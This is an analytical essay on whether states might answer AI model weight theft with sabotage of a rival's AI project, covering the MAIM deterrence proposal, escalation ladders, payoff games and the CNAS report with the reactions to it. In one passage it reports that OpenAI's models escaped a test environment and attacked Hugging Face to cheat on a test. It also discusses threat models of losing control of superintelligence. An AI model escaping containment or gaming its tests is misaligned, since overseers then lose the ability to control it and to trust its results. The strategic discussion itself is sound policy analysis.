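# Sabotage of a rival's AI project as a response to model weight theft

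## What a state gains by stealing model weights, and what sabotage means

Model weight theft is the unauthorized copying of the numbers that make an AI model work. When one state steals weights from a developer in another, the developer still has the original, but nobody can take the copy back. Some strategists argue that the victim could respond with sabotage, which means degrading or disabling the thief's AI project by cyberattack or force, or could threaten sabotage in advance to discourage the theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects in response to any bid for AI dominance, whether or not it began with a theft.

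### Weights, training and compute

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. RAND, an American research institute, uses the word to mean "all learnable parameters derived by training the model on massive datasets".

To train a model, a developer starts with more or less random numbers and has the program predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Software compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After a vast number of these corrections, the model predicts well enough to write, program and reason. This computation, called the training run, often takes months on many thousands of specialized chips. Further training on smaller sets of examples and exercises then turns the predictor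 into an assistant or an agent and makes it refuse dangerous requests.

Running a finished model is a separate job from training it. The chips load the weights, take in a user's text and compute an answer piece by piece, without changing the weights. One answer takes very little computation, but millions of answers, or thousands of AI agents working around the clock, require a great many chips. Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, so customers send questions and receive answers without getting access to the weights.

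Compute means the chips, the data centers that house them and the power that runs them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. They also cite analyses showing a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to create a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. Compute is therefore most of the cost of training a model, and a state that steals the weights gets the trained model without paying that cost.

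### What the thief gets and what it lacks

Leading closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. A thief with the weights and enough chips has a working model of the same quality on the day of the theft. It can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, and it has none of a legitimate company's legal or commercial reasons for caution.

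Stealing a model's weights gives a state the model's capability but not the chips to use it on a large scale. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. The difference matters a good deal if China steals from an American developer, the case most writers have in mind. The United States holds about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 14%, according to Just Security, a law and policy forum. A state with even fewer chips would struggle to make money from a stolen model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that Russia, for example, could not match OpenAI's prices if it sold public access to a copy, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Banerjee allows an exception for a model that the developer had never released and that gave the best performance for its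 price.

An intelligence service may want the model for only a few hundred hackers or weapons engineers, and a small share of a country's chips could serve them. A shortage of compute therefore limits a thief's use of the model across a whole economy well before it limits use by a single agency. The thief also needs engineers who can write or adapt the software that runs the model. To improve the model, it needs researchers and compute for further training.

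Without that further training, the copy doesn't improve, while the victim keeps developing better models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, again by Just Security's figures. If a thief with this lag steals the victim's best model, the gap closes at once. Three months later, the copy is three months behind the victim's newest work and four months ahead of anything the thief would have built alone. After seven months, the thief's own laboratories would have reached the copy's level anyway, and if the thief has only run the weights, it is seven months behind again.

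On these assumptions, a state that steals the weights gains about as much time as it was behind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That looks high when the lag is seven months, but the lag could grow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in their export controls and stopped rivals from copying models through their outputs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures. If it is right about their effect, they would also make theft more valuable, because a single theft would then gain a rival up to two years.

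This calculation omits some factors, most of which favor the thief. The thief can train the stolen model further, which gives its next project a better starting point. It can also use the model for AI research, and it can steal again, perhaps through the same vulnerability. The victim's best model may also be unreleased, which is why The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* treats the theft of internal models as the greater danger. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay, likewise treats the loss of an old model as much less serious than the loss of future ones.

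A lead of a few months may also come to matter more than it does now. The policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think that theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that if AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors (an intelligence recursion), a short gap in time could become a very wide gap in capability. Nobody can reliably predict how much a stolen copy would then be worth, since one taken just before the recursion began might be worth far more than one taken a year earlier, while one taken just after might be obsolete within weeks.

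### The public record of theft

There is no confirmed public case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft by anyone as of December 2025, and no developer or government appears to have announced one in the year since. Thefts could still have happened without becoming public, because copying a file leaves the original in place, a competent intelligence service hides its tracks, and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet.

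Strong defenses do not explain the absence of a known case. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights (as described in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not a government's skilled hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But in its own August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had written that its safeguards do not cover nation-state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no other frontier developer does better. Wildeford and Delaney go further and think China "very likely could" steal a model if it wanted to.

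Two other kinds of incident are often described as stolen AI. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate the answers of a better one. The technique is ordinary. Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate that Google distills its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger Gemini models. Developers object when a competitor does it at scale through fraudulent accounts. Mahmood told a committee of the House of Representatives that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of this in a February 2026 memo to the committee. In April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

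The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA followed with a joint advisory on September 8 that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reported that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

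The distillation campaigns are serious, but the imitators did not obtain any weights. An imitator pays part of the cost of training a new model, which is usually weaker than the original. The victim can also stop the copying by closing the accounts used to collect its model's answers, a remedy that isn't available after weight theft. Justifying sabotage as a response to distillation would require a separate argument, because the harm is smaller and milder responses remain available.

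The other kind of incident is unauthorized access that does not reach the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and carried out the attack to cheat on the test. Such break-ins show how vulnerable the industry's systems can be. No state was behind the Hugging Face attack, a possibility that anyone deciding within days whom to retaliate against would need to consider.

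### Sabotage, espionage and export controls

Sabotage damages a rival's AI project or makes it work worse. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options by how visible and how violent they are.

Covert sabotage is interference that the attacker hopes will pass unnoticed or look like an accident. For example, an attacker might interfere with a training run so that the finished model disappoints and its developers blame themselves. Stuxnet is the model for this kind of attack. It was malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program while operators saw normal readings. An overt cyberattack also works through computer systems, but the target can plainly see its effects, such as a data center losing cooling or power and shutting down. A kinetic attack destroys things physically, with a missile, a drone or a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are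 probably unnecessary because the quieter methods would be enough.

Espionage, by contrast, takes information and leaves the target running. Spies may help prepare sabotage by learning where a project is and what it depends on, but spying alone does not reduce the target's capacity. By this definition weight theft is espionage, though not everyone classifies it that way. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes a sample escalation ladder (a list of hostile acts ordered from mild to severe) that puts weight theft one rung above ordinary spying, alongside covert attacks on training runs. The defender of MAIM who answered Wildeford and Delaney gave as a reason for this that theft narrows the gap between two states much as an attack on the leader would. A victim that regards the theft as spying will probably see a cyberattack in return as escalation, while one that regards it as sabotage may see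 the same cyberattack as a response in kind.

A government that uses export controls forbids its own companies, and sometimes foreign ones, to sell chips or chip-making equipment to a rival. Unlike sabotage, this breaks nothing the rival already has. It slows the growth of the rival's compute and so limits how many copies of a stolen model the rival can run. A government can impose export controls without entering anyone's network or airspace, but they work slowly, and smugglers get around them.

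### What a response is for

A government may have any of several aims in responding to the theft of model weights, and the debate often fails to distinguish them. The narrowest aim is to stop the thief from using the stolen copy. This is perhaps also the hardest to achieve, since the thief can keep backups in several places. It succeeds only if the thief can no longer run the model anywhere.

Sabotage may instead aim to slow the thief's whole AI project, whatever part the stolen weights play in it. The attacker then targets data centers, power supplies and training runs, and does not need to know where the copies of the weights are. The benefit is measured in months of delay. Such an attack can also disrupt services unrelated to the theft, because the same data centers may serve hospitals, banks and ordinary users. The thief will therefore find it harder to see the attack as a limited response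 to a limited offense.

The victim may instead want to punish the thief, to deter it and others from stealing again. Sanctions or an attack on an asset unrelated to AI would do, provided the thief minds the loss more than it values the weights. Punishment can be severe and effective even if the stolen model keeps running, so the copy's survival doesn't mean the response failed. Conversely, a victim might destroy every copy and still deter nobody, if the thief concluded that it had lost little by trying.

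### Timing and deterrence

Strategists also classify attacks by timing. A state takes preventive action against a danger that is still some way off, while it has the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of the United States, which considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb. Pre-emptive action responds to an attack that seems imminent. For example, a victim might disable a data center because it believed the thief would use the stolen model against its power grid within hours. Retaliatory action follows harm already suffered, as when a state answers last month's theft with a cyberattack on the laboratory that received the weights. One strike can fit more than one category. A government may call a strike on the thief's data centers retaliation when its real concern is preventive, because the thief could train a better model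 next year.

The aim of deterrence is to make sabotage unnecessary. In deterrence by denial, a state discourages an act by making it likely to fail. The simplest example is better security for the weights, since a thief who expects to get nothing may not try. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens harm that outweighs the gain, as nuclear powers do when they promise to answer a nuclear attack in kind. Threats of sabotage can work either way. If a state announces that it will disable any data center that hosts a stolen model, it is trying to deny the thief the benefit of the theft. If it threatens the thief's military networks instead, it is threatening punishment, because the thief could still use the model but would be harmed in another way. MAIM relies mostly on denial, since a state that seeks AI dominance is supposed to expect that rivals will disable its project before it is finished.

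## The case for mutual threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten one another's leading AI projects even if no one advises it, and they think governments could turn those threats into a tolerable standoff. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google who led a US government commission on AI and national security, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Critics attacked the proposal from several sides. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the center, answered them in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025).

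### Why a state might hold back

The argument starts from a rival that is close to building superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might even undermine nuclear deterrence, leaving other states with no protection from it. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies. A state that takes both possibilities seriously has reason to stop the project even if it doesn't know which would happen. Promises of good behavior don't help much. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

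An intelligence recursion could prevent a state in second place from catching up, which states have often managed to do with new weapons. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the rough example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly gains 100,000 world-class AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. They would nominally equal ten million people, or 50,000 times the original staff. The real gain would be much smaller if the AI researchers had to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, but a small fraction of the nominal gain might still turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

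Proponents of MAIM infer that states will act before this happens. Governments may do so even if they are unsure that superintelligence would bring domination. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper, calls it "trampling" when a state uses a decisive advantage in AI to threaten another country's survival. The paper suggests that security officials could worry about this more and more as AI improves, even if the technical question remains uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and military hackers won't need much persuading, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already part of their job.

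That is plausible for the preparations but less so for the attack itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and his coauthors think states might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. The inference that states will act is therefore much stronger for the last months before superintelligence than for the years before that.

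States must also be able to sabotage a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are, because frontier AI development depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and too hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by diverting time and money from the project. How well the evidence supports this argument is a separate question. If it is right, a state considering a bid for dominance must expect rivals to stop its project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this expectation could restrain states without any treaty, provided they all understand their situation.

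In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a game in which two states each decide whether to race toward AGI, defined as AI that at least matches the most competent people at all intellectual work. People who favor racing would roughly give a state that races alone 4 points and the other state 0. If neither races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had raced.

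Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these scores are too favorable to racing, because a race brings dangers that its advocates underrate and the leader might lose its advantage through theft or sabotage. They lower the score for racing alone to 3 and the score when both race to 1. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it would still race if it expected the rival to, because racing would score 1 and holding back would score 0.

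A credible threat of sabotage could change the scores further. Suppose it lowers the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, because the racer will probably lose its project. Suppose it also raises the score of the state that holds back from 0 to 2, because that state can disable the racer's project and avoid domination. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the other state does, scoring 3 rather than 2 if the other state holds back and 2 rather than 1 if it races. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that MAIM needs the threat both to make racing less attractive and to protect the state that doesn't race. The example also depends on both states seeing the scores in the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this difficulty when they write that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work".

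Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a good objection to deterring a project by threatening to disable it. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or goes ahead and is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would hinder even a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what kind of state they were dealing with. This is a fair answer, but it concedes part of the objection, because a threat that only makes racing slower and more expensive is weaker than one that makes states hold back.

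### The escalation ladder

If a state acts against a rival's project, Hendrycks and colleagues want it to start with mild measures and escalate only as far as necessary. The mildest measure they list is espionage, which governments already expect of each other. In his interview, Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" on AI and doubted that China would need more spying capability than it already had.

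The target of covert sabotage may never be sure that anyone attacked it, because training runs often go badly for innocent reasons. This uncertainty keeps the risk of retaliation low, but it also makes the sabotage a poor warning, since a developer who blames bad luck will try again. Hendrycks and Khoja think that covert sabotage can still deter, because a state that knows sabotage is possible has to allow for it in its plans, even if it could never prove who was responsible.

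An attacker who launches an overt cyberattack gives up concealment but sends a clearer signal. Hendrycks and Khoja describe rising pressure of this sort as a form of communication. With each step, the rival learns that others object to its project and are willing to go further.

The next step in escalation is a kinetic attack on the data center, though Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an attacker could disable the nearby power plant instead. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, reports that Schmidt, speaking at a Washington technology fair, described a country about six months behind in AI that realizes it will never catch up and has to consider bombing the leader's data centers. Goldman traces MAIM to a 2021 book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, though Schmidt and different coauthors introduced it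 as a new concept in 2025.

Broader hostilities are at the top of the escalation ladder. A state might threaten assets unrelated to AI, or move up the existing escalation ladders for conventional and nuclear conflict. At that point, it relies more on punishment than on denial. This level matters even if no state ever reaches it, because a state that fails to stop a project by lesser means must choose between escalating and giving way.

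### Measures to keep the standoff stable

An escalation ladder prevents misunderstandings only if both sides know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to threatening projects, so that a rival doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the most severe threats to especially dangerous activities, above all an intelligence recursion. Critics doubt that states could define such thresholds precisely enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some ambiguity can also deter.

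States would also need good options short of a military attack. A government that can only bomb a data center has to choose between doing nothing and risking a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that states improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, and Hendrycks also wants the United States to get better at spying on foreign projects.

Hendrycks also suggests that countries build their largest data centers in remote places, much as Cold War planners came to prefer aiming nuclear weapons at military bases over aiming them at cities. An attacker could then shut down a data center's power supply without blacking out a city, which would limit the harm to civilians. This might also make an attack more tempting, because a government would hesitate less when no city is nearby. Supporters of MAIM can accept this, since they want the threat to be credible, but the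 added credibility helps only if the threat works well enough that nobody has to carry it out.

Advocates of MAIM also advise states not to harden their AI projects too much. A government would ordinarily put its most valuable data centers underground and protect them as well as it could. In a MAIM regime, this looks to rivals like preparation for a bid for dominance, because a state with an invulnerable project can ignore them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which strong security rules out both hacking and covert sabotage. Only missile threats are left, and a state might fire on a data center because it wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced system there. Leaving projects somewhat exposed to cyberattack keeps less violent options available.

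Inspection would reduce the need to guess. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another observe their territory from the air. For AI, states could verify the location of chips, or let an AI inspector examine a data center and report only whether the work there complied with an agreement. A state with this information would be less likely to attack a facility that merely runs chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja believe the threat of sabotage would help bring about such agreements, because governments rarely open their facilities without a strong reason and no wary state would accept a halt to development unless it could detect and stop violations.

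Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage will delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a system that relies more on verification. Hendrycks has said that countries might eventually accept the development of superintelligence under multilateral arrangements that shared the benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect the standoff to be temporary, because algorithms and chips will keep improving. Developers may eventually be able to advance beyond today's most capable AI without huge data centers, which would leave no obvious target to threaten.

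### How stolen weights fit in

MAIM's ladder places theft beside covert sabotage, as something a worried state might do to a rival, although most people would think of theft as the offense and sabotage as the response. MAIM's proponents mainly have in mind a case where one state is pulling ahead and others want to stop it, so the thief is one of the states trying to deter the leader.

A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay called theft "arguably a type of maiming attack", since it narrows the gap between rivals as sabotage would. But sabotage narrows the gap by making the most advanced AI less capable, whereas theft gives a second state a copy of it.

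In their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues advise developers to keep weights out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors, but they consider security against a superpower implausible and warn that it would "heighten MAIM escalation risks". In the interview, Hendrycks also gave practical reasons. He said that a large share of the top researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and he thought that dismissing them, or requiring everyone to get a security clearance, would wreck the companies' competitiveness. Even with such measures, he expected that securing the weights would take many years and be less stable than mutual visibility.

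Theft might therefore make the weaker state less likely to use violence, because being able to steal the leader's models gives it some insurance against being left behind. Better security takes that insurance away. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to saying this when they suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They don't recommend tolerating theft, but their argument gives the victim a reason not to make it impossible.

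A stolen copy eases the follower's fear of domination but not the fear that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, which is the other half of MAIM's first premise. If anything, theft makes that danger worse, because a thief with enough chips could use the stolen model to start its own recursion. The copy also protects the follower least when protection is needed most, because it becomes outdated fastest during a recursion. And the stolen weights are only as safe as the thief's own security. If a criminal group stole them from the thief, the original theft would have undone the part of the strategy that aims to keep dangerous models from rogue actors.

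The framework offers little support for a government that wants to retaliate after its model weights are stolen. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. A state disables a project because it sees an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Theft alone would therefore not justify an attack under MAIM if the thief only ran the copy and remained behind. The victim would have grounds to act if the thief used the stolen model to begin a recursion, but it would have had the same grounds if the thief had built the model itself.

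*AI Security Priorities* instead recommends that the United States commit to specific responses to weight theft, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Officials would follow a detailed, largely classified policy, and the government would publish a shorter, vaguer statement to warn potential thieves. This is deterrence by punishment, and theft is one of the acts it is meant to prevent. A government could in principle combine it with MAIM by imposing sanctions for theft and reserving sabotage for an intelligence recursion. But if the sanctions prevented theft, weaker states would lose the reassurance that theft gives them.

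### A prediction and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a claim about how states will behave or about how they should. The same commenter conceded that the paper could have been clearer and separated the two. As a description, MAIM means that states can watch and cripple any AI project that needs a vast concentration of compute, and that they have reason to do so when a rival gets far ahead or seems likely to lose control. As a recommendation, it means that states should keep their projects vulnerable to one another even as technology makes this harder, for instance because training needs fewer chips or can be spread across many sites. Some of this would need agreement, but a state could impose some of it alone by threatening to attack any large data center that a rival tried to build underground.

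Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate attacks and hope the threat will make them unnecessary. The prediction concerns a later stage of AI development. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be in the future, not what China was then thinking. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the stakes become clearer, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right, but their argument rests on what states ought to find rational, and there is little state behavior so far to test it against.

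The recommendation could be mistaken even if the prediction is correct. A country that expected sabotage might instead harden its data centers, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any interference. Wildeford and Delaney call this a risky alternative that would keep an American victory possible, and the defender of MAIM agreed that it was plausible, though destabilizing. If the prediction is wrong and rivals never intended to attack, the recommendation could also do harm, because a country that left its laboratories open to foreign spies for the sake of stability would lose its models and gain nothing in return.

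Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply to critics of MAIM, which is that many of the complaints are really about racing to superintelligence. States would fear a runaway rival, misjudge its progress and consider attacking it even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This reply strongly supports clear warnings, inspections and data centers away from cities, most of which would be worth having even if MAIM's prediction failed. It gives much weaker support for holding back on security, because a country that does so takes on the added risk from the first day and benefits only if its rivals think as the theory expects.

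## The case for striking back after a theft

MAIM gives a victim no reason to retaliate for the theft itself, so a government that wants to strike back needs other arguments. It might want to recover its lead, gain time for defense or safety research, or deter further thefts. These aims call for different attacks, and achieving one may not achieve the others.

### Recovering the lead

Some writers want their own country to lead in AI because they think the lead would decide wars. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could then disable them. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic worries that powerful AI could remove that limit on their power.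 A government that accepts either argument will strongly want to regain its lead after a theft.

Suppose the victim was seven months ahead before the theft, and the thief can now improve the stolen model as fast as the victim improves the original. The theft cuts that lead to zero, and it stays there. If an attack then stops the thief's training for four months, the victim gains a four-month lead, even though the thief can still run the stolen copy.

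The thief may sabotage the victim's project in return. If each state stops the other's training for four months, the two are level again, and every other country has gained four months on both. The victim gains only the difference between the two delays, so retaliation restores its lead only if the thief's delay is longer.

Retaliation is also worth less against a thief that would fall behind anyway. A thief that progresses at half the victim's pace falls about two weeks further behind every month, so after eight months it is four months behind without any attack. An American government that trusts its advantage in chips therefore needs sabotage less. An attack would help the victim most against a thief with nearly as much compute, but that thief would probably also be the most capable of hitting back.

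### Gaining time

The victim still has a copy of the stolen model, so it can find out what the thief might do with it. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the victim can use it to find and repair flaws in its own banks and power grids. Sabotage that delays the thief by a few weeks could prevent a lot of damage, provided the banks and utilities install the repairs in that time. But the sabotage would have to stop the thief from running the model at all, which is much harder than slowing down further training because hackers need so few chips to run it.

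A leader might also strike back to gain time to make its own AI safe. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast that includes a theft of weights, researchers at the leading American company find signs that their newest model is working against them. They want to stop using it, but the Chinese project is only two months behind. Some colleagues object that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty.

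If an attack delayed that rival by six months, the American company could stop for eight months before the rival caught up. But nothing would oblige it to stop. A government that had just attacked another country to stay ahead might prefer to use the eight months to get further ahead. The thief might also respond by hurrying, which would leave it less time for safety work. The safety argument for retaliation is convincing only if the victim has committed to slowing down, and a victim that could make that commitment could also offer it in negotiations.

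### Making the next theft a bad bargain

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a paper for RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a game. Both economies would grow fastest if the two states cooperated. If they play only once, though, each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Retaliation has no purpose in a one-round game because there are no later rounds to influence. A state that punishes a theft accepts a loss now in the hope of preventing later thefts.

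Whether the threat of sabotage deters theft depends on what the thief expects. Suppose the thief values the weights at 10 points and is certain that the victim would respond with damage worth 12. Stealing them would leave it 2 points worse off. Now suppose it expects a response only half the time, because the victim may fail to notice the theft, fail to identify the thief or decide not to act. The expected damage falls to 6 points, so the thief expects to gain 4 points by stealing the weights. To deter it, the victim would have to threaten damage of more than 20 points. In general, the damage must exceed the value of the weights divided by the probability of a response.

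The weights of a frontier model are very valuable, and a victim may never notice that someone has copied them. The threatened damage therefore has to be very large to deter a thief, which makes the threat harder to believe. A victim could do better by making a response more likely, for instance by getting better at detecting and tracing thefts.

Sanctions could deter weight theft just as sabotage could, if they hurt enough. But sabotaging the thief's AI project also makes the stolen weights less useful to the thief. The sabotage has to be visible to work well as a deterrent.

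### When the leader is the attacker

Most writing on MAIM describes a weaker state sabotaging the leader because it fears domination. After a theft, the leader is the one that considers attacking a state that has just caught up.

This weakens the leader's justification. A follower can say it is protecting itself against a rival that may soon be able to dominate it. A leader whose model has been copied has lost its superiority but may be in no danger of domination. If it disables the thief's data centers to get ahead again, the thief can describe the attack as a bid for dominance, which states are expected to resist with sabotage under MAIM. A victim that used MAIM to justify its retaliation would therefore give the thief a reason to attack in turn.

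The leader has a grievance that the follower in MAIM lacks, because the thief acted first. This would probably matter to voters and allies, and it bears on whether retaliation is lawful. It would matter less to a Chinese government that regarded the theft as ordinary espionage.

If the United States and China each disabled some of the other's data centers, amounting to 5% of the world's high-end AI compute on each side, the United States would lose about 7% of its compute and China about 36%, because China starts with less. An American government could therefore come out ahead in an even exchange of attacks on data centers, as long as the exchange went no further. A weaker state that attacks a leader under MAIM would instead lose the larger share of its own compute in such an exchange.

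A leader would normally have an advantage in cyberattacks too, because it has the better AI. Theft reduces that advantage just when the leader wants to use it. If the stolen model was the leader's best at hacking, the thief can have it search its own networks for the flaws that the leader would exploit. The thief needs some time to get the model running, so the leader has a reason to strike quickly. But striking quickly is dangerous, because the leader would have to act before it had fully investigated who was responsible.

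### Stokes on a rival that gets ahead

The proposal that brought sabotage of Chinese AI into the news in 2026 came from *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its author, Jacob Stokes, works at CNAS and served on President Obama's national security staff. The paper considers what would happen if AGI were imminent or already existed, and is mostly about what the United States should do if China might get there first. The proposal does not deal with theft by China.

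Stokes divides the competition into four phases. At first both states are pursuing AGI. Then one is on the cusp of it, then only one has it, and finally both have it. He warns that these phases may blur together, since nobody may be able to observe the moment AGI arrives.

A state that is behind could try sabotage or military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" tries to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks that the cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also discusses military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system is finished. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that at an online event in early September he urged the Department of Defense, the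 National Security Agency and other agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Stokes acknowledged that strikes could lead to a general war.

CNAS's recommendations are milder than the headlines about them. It advises the U.S. government to track progress toward AGI, talk to China about it, and run an exercise that tests "when and how" the United States might intervene to stop China from developing it. The report also gives reasons not to rush. A state with AGI would not automatically dominate others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. Chinese policy on AGI is a messy mixture of aims, and AGI may never matter as much to China's AI community as it does to Silicon Valley. An official who accepted these points would need strong evidence before approving an attack.

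RAND has already run exercises of this kind, playing one scenario six times for *Infinite Potential*. Participants learned from simulated intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then had to agree on advice for the President. An exercise about theft would need a different opening scenario. The participants would have to decide how sure they were of the culprit, how much the stolen copy was worth, and whether an attack could still change anything.

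Stokes's argument does not transfer easily to theft. If China stole an American AGI system, the world would jump from Stokes's phase in which one state has AGI to the phase in which both do, and there would be no laggard left to sabotage the leader. An American attack could then aim only to push China back into second place or to stop it from moving ahead. Stokes's reasoning is of some use only for the second aim.

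The CNAS report recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and Stokes thinks that China's alleged record of stealing American technology would justify this. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with a policy of retaliation, because if Washington announced that the theft of a frontier model justifies sabotage, China could use the same rule to justify sabotaging American data centers after an American theft.

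### Reactions to the proposal

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called strikes on Chinese data centers reckless because they would risk a war between two nuclear powers over what the centers might be used for later. Guancha approvingly reported his criticism and accused Stokes of treating a hypothetical technology as grounds for attacking civilian infrastructure. It also noted that a think tank's report is not American policy. Chinese state media likened such strikes to terrorism, according to WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news report.

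The most detailed Chinese reply came from Hu Xijin, a retired editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* who still has a large following online. Hu (2026) wrote that China should treat a military strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He called for China to respond by hitting American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, and also targets in the United States, for instance with a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile. He wants China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible.

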